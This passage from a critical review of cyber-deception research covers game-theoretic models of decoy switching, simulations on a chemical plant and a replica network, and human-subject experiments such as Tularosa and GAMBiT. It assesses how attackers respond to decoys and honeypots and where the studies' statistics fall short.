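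A real Parrondo effect needs a quantity that one game changes and that affects the odds in the other, as capital does in Parrondo's original games. In Yang and Zhu's example, the attacker's position can't be that quantity because it doesn't affect his chance of advancing, but his belief could be. A few stages without deception, in which he advances easily, make him less suspicious of decoy files, so they may fool him for longer when the defender activates them. To test this, one would count every stage payoff regardless of belief, allow techniques to be reused, and make the defender alternate between modes without observing the attacker. If she still did better than with either mode alone, the comparison with Parrondo would be sound.

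### A chemical plant

Huang and Zhu linked the end of their game to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer model of a chemical plant that makes two liquid products from four gases. In their scenario, the attacker sends phishing emails, then tries to escalate his access rights, and finally falsifies the readings of up to two sensors. He wants the plant to run inefficiently without setting off an alarm, and he avoids shutting it down because that would give him away.

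Simulations of the plant measured the financial damage through its hourly earnings, the value of its output minus operating costs, under four levels of attacker access. The plant was fairly resilient. In one run, the attacker doubled the readings from two sensors, then lost access to one after 6 hours and the other after 36. Earnings recovered partly within about 16 hours of the first loss and fully within about 13 hours of the second. The damage at the last stage of the attack therefore comes from a model of how the plant works, but the payoffs for phishing and escalation are still assumptions.

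The defender is either sophisticated or primitive, the user is either an attacker or an employee, and each hides their type from the other. In equilibrium, a sophisticated defender's payoff was up to 56% higher than a primitive one's. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful information beforehand raised the defender's payoff by up to 41% and lowered the attacker's by up to 38%.

An attacker who passed for a legitimate user cost the sophisticated defender up to $55,570 compared with a game in which both sides knew everything. If the defender also hid her own type, the loss fell to $35,570. That is a reduction of 36%. The paper gives it as 64%, which is the share of the loss that remains. So hiding her type helped, but she would have gained more from knowing who the attacker was.

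Concealment helped because, at the last stage, the attacker became more cautious once he thought the defender was at least as likely to be sophisticated as primitive. A primitive defender could then save money by monitoring selectively, as a sophisticated one would, and a sophisticated one could relax too. This comparison isolates the value of concealment better than Yang and Zhu's does, because the defender's abilities stay the same and only the attacker's knowledge changes. But her type is fixed for the whole game, so the study doesn't address when she should switch.

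### A replica of a real network

Of these models, the one in Hammar and Stadler's study of a defender with seven defensive actions comes closest to a working network. They built a replica network with 31 devices, including web servers, databases and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. Simulated customers arrived at random, about 20 in each 30-second step. The attacker ran real scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits for known vulnerabilities.

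Hammar and Stadler recorded the alerts over 23,000 steps, or about eight days of operation, and used them to estimate how many alerts to expect with and without an intrusion. They then used these estimates in a faster simulation, where attacker and defender repeatedly learned to respond to each other. After each of 500 rounds of learning, they tested the current strategies in 500 simulated intrusions and 5 on the replica. They repeated the whole procedure four times.

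Intrusions lasted 2 steps on average with the learned strategy, compared with 3 for a defender who followed Snort's recommendations. Intrusions lasted almost no time against a defender who acted on every alert, but only because she tended to use up all seven actions, including closing the gateway, before any attack began, and she blocked nearly all the customers' traffic. The learned strategy blocked slightly more customer traffic than Snort and much more of the attacker's.

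The fixed strategies did worse and worse as the attacker learned, so testing them only against the first-round attacker would have overstated their performance. Yang and Zhu's switching plan has never been tested this way, because the attacker in their model learns only about the mode, not the plan.

Results on the replica were almost the same as in the simulation, which suggests that the estimated alert rates were good enough. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not test the strategies on the live network. Their attacker chooses when to start and stop but draws his commands at random in between, so he can't look for a way in that triggers fewer alerts.

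### What the attacker knows about the defence

In Yang and Zhu's model, the attacker knows how the defender would behave in every mode. Three studies from 2026 change what the attacker knows or how well he uses it.

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, compare attackers who know exactly where the defender has put her detectors, attackers who hold uncertain beliefs about it, and attackers who know nothing. The attacker moves through a network while the defender is away, and she returns at random times. If he takes λ steps per hour on average and she returns λ_D times per hour, he completes at least n steps before she is back with probability

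(λ / (λ + λ_D))ⁿ.

At nine attacker steps for every visit, he completes two steps 81% of the time and four steps 66% of the time.

Their worked example has two short routes to the asset, one through node B and one through node C, and a long route through D and E. If nothing stops him, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.80 on a short route and 0.35 on the long one. The defender can protect one node. If he knows which, he takes an unprotected short route and succeeds with probability 0.80 whatever she does. If he is unsure and she can predict which way he leans, she protects that node and stops him completely. (The paper has him choose the node he thinks more likely to be protected, which is backwards, but swapping the two nodes repairs the argument.)

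Kouam and Rass report that the attacker's chance of success in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The 0.60 is an average over all four nodes the defender might protect, including D and E, which he never visits. They allow her only fixed placements because, they say, real security teams find random ones hard to carry out. If she tossed a coin to choose between B and C, he would succeed only 40% of the time, even if he knew she was doing so. A defender could therefore get much of the benefit of secrecy in this example by hiding only the result of a single coin toss. Kouam and Rass also apply their methods to attack graphs of a demonstration network and two industrial robots, and report that optimised placement clearly outperforms simple rules.

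### Attackers who make mistakes

*Beyond Best Response* keeps the assumption that the attacker is informed but lets him make poor choices. He picks target j with probability proportional to exp(λU_j), where U_j is his expected payoff from that target and λ now measures how rational he is. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he gets closer to always choosing the best target. If his expected payoff is 1 higher for one target than for another, he is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it at λ = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at λ = 2.

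The study places decoys on networks of 8 and 16 nodes built around eight real vulnerabilities. It compares a defender who plans for an attacker who makes mistakes with a defender who plans for a perfect attacker. The defender who plans for mistakes does better in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed λ and true λ, even when the λ she assumes is badly wrong.

In the main 16-node game, the defender gained between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a total of about −77, which is less than 1%. The abstract's gains of 46 to 175% come from a separate set of 25 parameter settings, with the payoffs rescaled for each one. That set includes the main game's default capture reward, where the reported gain is at least 77%, so the rescaling probably explains much of the difference. But the absolute effect isn't always small. With an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the defender who planned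 for a perfect attacker expected −63 and got about −80.

The defender's result is disappointing because a plan made for a perfectly rational attacker often leaves him indifferent among several targets, and the usual solution method assumes that he then chooses the one the defender prefers. An attacker who is even slightly random spreads his attacks over all of them, and the main game had five such targets. The switching model has the same problem, because its plan depends on how the solver breaks ties between modes that the attacker finds equally likely.

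The researchers also tried 18 attackers with various decision rules. The defender who allowed for mistakes did better against 12, about the same against two, and slightly worse against four. Three of those four attack a random target 10%, 25% and 50% of the time, respectively, and the best target otherwise. The fourth always attacks the target that would be best if the defender spread her decoys evenly. Allowing for mistakes therefore risked little in these simulations, but the game lasts one round, so neither side can learn from earlier rounds, and the values of λ come from experiments on physical security.

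*Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lets both sides adapt. A fleet of surveillance drones includes "honey drones", which send stronger radio signals than the others to attract an attacker who wants to overload the fleet with traffic. Stronger signals attract him from further away but drain the battery faster. The defender learns by trial and error which signal strengths to use, and a hypergame analysis guides her early choices so she doesn't start from scratch.

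Wan and colleagues report up to twice the mission performance of defences without honey drones. Those defences also lack the new learning method. The comparison supports the use of honey drones, but measuring the gain from the hypergame would require comparing two defenders who both have them.

### What more runs can't settle

Two hundred runs can estimate a frequency near one half to within about 7 percentage points. A strategy that never loses in 200 runs could still lose up to about 1.5% of the time in the long run. More runs would narrow these margins, but they wouldn't reveal errors in the table of probabilities that every run uses, such as a 0.1 chance of an intruder advancing against decoy files if the real chance is 0.4. Yang and Zhu's model is small enough for a short program to compute the averages exactly, so random runs are hardly necessary.

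Simulation is more useful for testing which assumptions a conclusion depends on. In the switching model, that would mean varying the missing probability, the belief threshold, the attacker's initial belief and the discount factor to see whether the advice to activate decoy files at stage 1 or 2 still holds. It would also mean fixing the defender's plan and letting a new attacker, one who wants the asset, search for the best way to beat it. If he finds an easy way to do so, the plan has failed, however well it did against the original attacker. If he doesn't, that is decent evidence that the plan is sound within the model.

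Researchers can measure some of the missing numbers on replicas. Hammar and Stadler's method would work for deception too. Researchers could put decoy files on a copy of the company's file server, run attack tools against it, and measure how much the decoys delay them. This wouldn't measure how quickly a person stops believing in the files, because an automated tool opens either every file that matches its search or none of them, and it doesn't become suspicious after opening several forgeries.

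## Experiments with human attackers

The switching model assumes that an intruder's belief about the mode changes predictably and guides his actions. In their September paper, Yang and Zhu relax part of this assumption by simulating attackers who update their beliefs badly. Other researchers have watched real people, many of them professionals, attack networks that contain deceptions.

### Attackers who update badly

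Confirmation bias is the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Yang and Zhu represent it as a weighted average of the attacker's old belief and the Bayesian posterior:

b_cb′(θ) = λ b_cb(θ) + (1 − λ) b′(θ).

Here b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge by the latest evidence and ignore how likely something was beforehand. To model it, Yang and Zhu delete the old belief from the update:

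b_brn′(θ) is proportional to T^θ(s′ | s, a_d, a_a) × π_d(a_d | s, θ) × π_a(a_a | s).

Suppose an attacker gives a belief of 0.1 to the strong technique from the earlier illustration, under which a failure is 3.5 times as likely as without it. If he sees only his own progress and λ is 0.5, his belief changes as follows:

| What he has seen | Bayesian | Confirmation bias | Base-rate neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
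| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One failure | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Two failures | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Three failures | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Four failures | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Four failures, then an advance | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

(The confirmation-bias column assumes that he applies Bayes' rule to his own biased belief. If he averaged his belief with that of a perfect Bayesian, he would pass one half after three failures.)

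Both formulas are crude versions of the biases they are named after. The first slows every change of belief, even one that confirms what the attacker already thought, an effect psychologists usually call conservatism. The second makes him forget everything before the latest stage, whereas people who neglect base rates usually give them too little weight rather than none.

Yang and Zhu simulated each kind of attacker 200 times, with ten stages, two switches and λ = 0.5. The defender earned the most against attackers with base-rate neglect, less against those with confirmation bias and the least against Bayesian attackers. It makes sense that the defender earned more against confirmation-biased attackers than against Bayesian ones, because slow learners stay fooled for longer.

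The result for base-rate neglect is harder to explain, since in the table that attacker is the first to suspect deception. One possible reason is that evidence at the software company is weaker. If he sees only his own progress and the defender always matches the mode, a single failure can never raise his belief in the decoy files above 0.4, and he doesn't accumulate evidence across failures. But if he also sees the defender's effort, as in the published formula, and she always matches the mode, he recognises every switch immediately, while a Bayesian who was certain of the old mode keeps believing in it. The attacker who neglects base rates should then be the hardest of the three to fool. The ranking therefore depends on how the simulated defender behaved, and the paper doesn't report how often she failed to match the mode.

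The simulated defender also knows which bias the attacker has and plans for it, so the ranking reflects both the attacker's mistake and her knowledge of it. Yang and Zhu don't test a defender who guesses the bias wrongly. A real defender would have to infer the bias from the attacker's behaviour while he was reacting to her deceptions.

### Do people respond to signals?

In laboratory games, researchers can calculate what a Bayesian would do and compare it with what people do. *Design of Dynamic and Personalized Deception* (Gonzalez, 2019) describes a game in which participants look for treasure in one of two boxes over 50 rounds. An algorithm protects one box at random. Opening an unprotected box earns 100 points, opening a protected one loses 50, and walking away earns nothing. After a participant picks a box, the algorithm may warn that it could be protected, and some warnings are false.

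Three groups of 100 people took part. The algorithm warned about protected boxes 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group, and about unprotected boxes half as often. In every group, a box with a warning is therefore protected with probability 2/3, and opening it is worth (1/3 × 100) − (2/3 × 50) = 0 on average. A Bayesian is indifferent between opening and not opening a box with a warning, and should always open a box without one.

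Signalling reduced attacks in all three groups, and participants opened protected boxes more often when warnings were rarer. A Bayesian who withdrew after every warning would show the same pattern, opening a protected box in none of the rounds in the first group, 12.5% in the second and 25% in the third. A message that the box might be protected deterred participants more than a message that it might not be.

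In a second game, about insider attacks, Gonzalez's group adjusted the signals to each person. They used a model of learning from experience, in which people judge an option by the remembered results of similar choices. The model predicted the behaviour of about 56% of participants well. The other 44% or so attacked at least 95% of the time, and most said in a follow-up survey that they had ignored the signal. When the researchers removed the signal from the model's memory, the model closely matched these participants' behaviour too.

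Ignoring a signal isn't always a mistake. In the box game, someone who opens every box earns as much on average as someone who obeys every warning, because the designers set the odds so that a warned attacker expects the same payoff from attacking as from withdrawing. They assumed that he would withdraw. The difference between these two kinds of people matters a lot in the switching model, though. If an attacker ignores evidence or never suspects deception, the defender has no reason to replace a technique that works. A switching plan designed for an average attacker might work poorly against both people who ignore warnings and people who obey them.

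People may also care about more than the average payoff. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* examined how people respond when a defender disguises machines' configurations, and found that they generally preferred certainty. In the switching papers' models, an attacker is indifferent between a sure gain and a gamble with the same average.

### Telling attackers about the deception

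The Tularosa study gives the most direct evidence on what happens when attackers suspect deception. It recruited red teamers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their own networks. The study varied both whether the network contained decoys and whether participants received the one-sentence warning "There may be deception on the network."

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 123 of 139 participants. Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a network with 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans much like real machines but blocked every attempt to break in.

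The table shows some of the results. EternalBlue is a well-known way of breaking into Windows, and the researchers had left several machines vulnerable to it.

| Group | People | Average successful exploits reported | Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
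| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful exploits (p = 0.011). Of their commands that included a machine's address, 52% included a decoy's. All of these participants set off a decoy alert before reporting a break-in on a real machine. The difference in stolen files fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

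The evidence about the warning is less clear. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, but some of their support comes from comparing the group that had both decoys and a warning with the group that had neither. This mixes the effect of the warning with that of the decoys. In the cleaner comparison, between the two groups with decoys, warned participants aimed the attack tool Metasploit at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average against 1.7) and touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones.

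Ferguson-Walter and colleagues read all of these differences as signs that the warning helped the defender. They interpret the early contact as an eager hunt for the deception, and the rarer logins as a lack of progress. The rarer logins could also mean that warned attackers were better at leaving decoys alone. The paper omits comparisons that weren't significant, so readers can't tell how many measures showed no effect of the warning.

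In the Tularosa study, the group that faced decoys and was warned about them suspected deception more than the control group did, but still made little progress. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. The warning therefore did not eliminate the decoys' value, which is a problem for the switching model's rule that stage payoffs stop once the attacker has recognised the deception.

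This slow learning doesn't necessarily show that the attackers reasoned badly. In the switching model, each failure is separate evidence. On a real network, an exploit that fails because the machine is patched will fail every time, so five failures may be no more informative than one. The participants with decoys but no warning saw 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, almost three times as many as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias was the reason, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a Bayesian who thought deception very unlikely would also suspect his tools first.

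With no decoys present, the warning had no statistically significant effect. Some participants still blamed deception for their failures, and one wrote that the network "was filled with deception". The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps.

The participants had a day for a task that usually takes many of them a week or more, and faced no punishment if a defender caught them. The decoys were also the simplest kind. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, describes a separate experiment that tested deception on the machine itself, with false responses to certain commands. None of its participants knew about the deception. The deception stopped more people from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised, so the effect of deception on progress isn't limited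 to decoy machines.

### Trying to trigger biases

Yang and Zhu belong to the team behind the GAMBiT project, which set out to exploit attackers' biases with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of experiments between July 2024 and March 2025, with 61 participants who had passed a hacking skills test. Each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated company with 38 virtual machines, 13 of them on the path to the most valuable targets.

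The first round, with 19 people, and the third, with 22, included "triggers", which were planted features meant to set off particular biases. The second round had 20 people and no triggers, so it served as the control. (Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, which describes the data, list 20 people in the third round.)

One trigger was a group of accounts with names ending in "-adm" that seemed to have administrator rights, although hidden settings had removed them. The designers believed that an attacker who trusted the names without checking would be neglecting base rates. Another trigger was a note containing credentials, a quick but risky alternative to a slower exploit. Other triggers included a password-protected decoy file and a command that secretly closed the attacker's session.

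The control group got further into the network than the groups with triggers (p = 0.0495). This is weak evidence, because correcting for even two comparisons would make the difference non-significant. Most participants never got past the second of twelve ranks of progress, so progress also varied little.

The effect on where participants spent their effort is stronger. In the control round, 68% of commands went to machines on the attack path, compared with 50% in the third round (p = 0.003). The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 31 percentage points for the difference. One sentence in the paper describes the change as an increase, but the averages clearly show a drop. Participants with triggers also set off more alerts on an early machine (p = 0.038), which would make them easier to detect.

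These differences may not all come from the triggers. The researchers ran the rounds one after another and improved their instruments between rounds. Beltz and colleagues also report only some of several overlapping measures of diverted effort.

The results are even harder to attribute to particular biases. The false administrator accounts didn't significantly change how often people used such accounts or how soon they first tried to gain higher privileges. The command that closed sessions didn't noticeably increase the number of reconnections. The note with credentials drew activity to the machine that held it, but trying a password takes seconds, so an unbiased attacker might well try it too.

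The project's definitions of loss aversion also conflict. The note is supposed to exploit loss aversion by pushing attackers towards a risky shortcut, but the software that estimates attackers' biases treats loss aversion as a preference for less risky actions. It also counts repeating a success or abandoning a failure as a sign of base-rate neglect, although a Bayesian would often do the same. These scores therefore can't show whether attackers follow either of Yang and Zhu's biased updates. To test that, researchers would need to know what an attacker believed before and after seeing a piece of evidence.

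Yang and Zhu also took the layout of their example network from GAMBiT, along with the form, but not the values, of the attacker's probabilities of advancing. The values they used may be far from GAMBiT's data. With the published probability of 0.3 per stage, an attacker who faces no deception gets past the IT department within ten stages 85% of the time. Most GAMBiT participants didn't get that far in sixteen hours. If sixteen hours corresponded to ten stages, the probability would have to be about 0.16 for half of the attackers to get no further than IT. The length of a stage is arbitrary, so the data don't contradict the model, but anyone who used it to plan for real intrusions would first have to set that length.

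### Changing the deception partway through

The main recommendation from the switching model concerns when to activate a deception. Aggarwal, Gonzalez and Dutt (2020) ran the closest laboratory test of this using *HackIT*, which simulates a network where participants scan machines, break in and try to steal credit-card data. In rounds with deception, the honeypots were easy to exploit. One group had these rounds early and the other had them late. The late group directed a larger share of its attacks at honeypots and a smaller share at real machines.

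This appears to conflict with Yang and Zhu's advice to activate the decoy files at stage 1 or 2. Participants may have learned to trust their scans during the rounds without deception, which would have made the later trap more effective. Yang and Zhu's deception also slows the attacker directly, so each stage of waiting loses some of that delay. HackIT measured which machines people attacked, not whether an intruder reached one critical asset before a deadline. The best time to start may depend on whether a deception works mainly by luring attackers or by slowing them.

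Other experiments varied the amount of deception. *Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game* (Katakwar, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) defines a game by the number of servers, the number of honeypots among them and how many servers the attacker may probe before attacking. *Modeling the effects of different honeypot proportions in a deception-based security game* used this game with 60 participants, 20 for each proportion. With more honeypots, participants attacked honeypots more often and also more often chose not to attack. Picking servers at random would also produce more attacks on honeypots, but the increase in choosing not to attack suggests that participants became more cautious as the danger grew, as the attacker does in the honeypot signalling game.

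The second day of the Tularosa study was the nearest thing to a real switch. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) reports that the control group now faced decoys, both groups that had faced decoys lost them, and nobody received a warning, including the group that had received only a warning the day before. The control group's change resembles a defender's first switch from no deception to decoys. The 2021 analysis compares the groups within a single day, so it doesn't measure the effect of these changes.

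None of these studies tests a switching budget. The experimenters decided when the deception changed, rather than a defender responding to an attacker, and GAMBiT's triggers stayed fixed throughout each round. Researchers could do much of a proper test with existing methods. GAMBiT participants already filled in a questionnaire every hour. Researchers could add a question about how likely deception seemed, activate decoys at a randomly chosen hour, and compare one switch with two. This would measure how belief in deception rises after a switch, which is currently an assumption in the model.

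### Honeypots on the open internet

In *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (2021), Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer tested a game-theoretic design against real intruders. In their model's equilibrium, a honeypot allows a command, blocks it or insults the attacker, each with probability one third. They ran one honeypot with these probabilities, a second with probabilities from an earlier machine-learning system, and a third that allowed every command it supported.

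The aim was to keep intruders busy, and the simplest honeypot did this at least as well as the others:

| Honeypot | Sessions | Median length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic rule | 14 | 119 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Machine-learning rule | 67 | 170 seconds | 420 seconds |
| Allows every command | 149 | 235 seconds | 423 seconds |

Fourteen sessions are too few to show that the game-theoretic rule was worse, and the honeypot using it went online eleven weeks after the other two. The sessions also weren't all independent, since nine on the second honeypot came from one address and probably one person. That person responded to blocks and insults by typing the same command again, so more commands didn't mean the defender learned more.

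Many intruders also departed from the model in a more basic way by logging in and then typing nothing, whereas the attacker in the equilibrium always attacks. Schneider and colleagues had leaked the passwords on public websites to attract visitors, and some may have been checking only that the passwords worked. The software also ended most long sessions after about 15 minutes, which leaves little time for an attacker to grow suspicious or for a defender to change her approach.

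Automated attacks usually reach a new honeypot within minutes. Schneider and colleagues wanted to study people, so they set strong passwords and blocked addresses that repeatedly failed to log in. Neither their experiment nor the others measured how automated attackers respond to decoys. A second set of the same three honeypots, with weak passwords and no blocking, would have provided a comparison.
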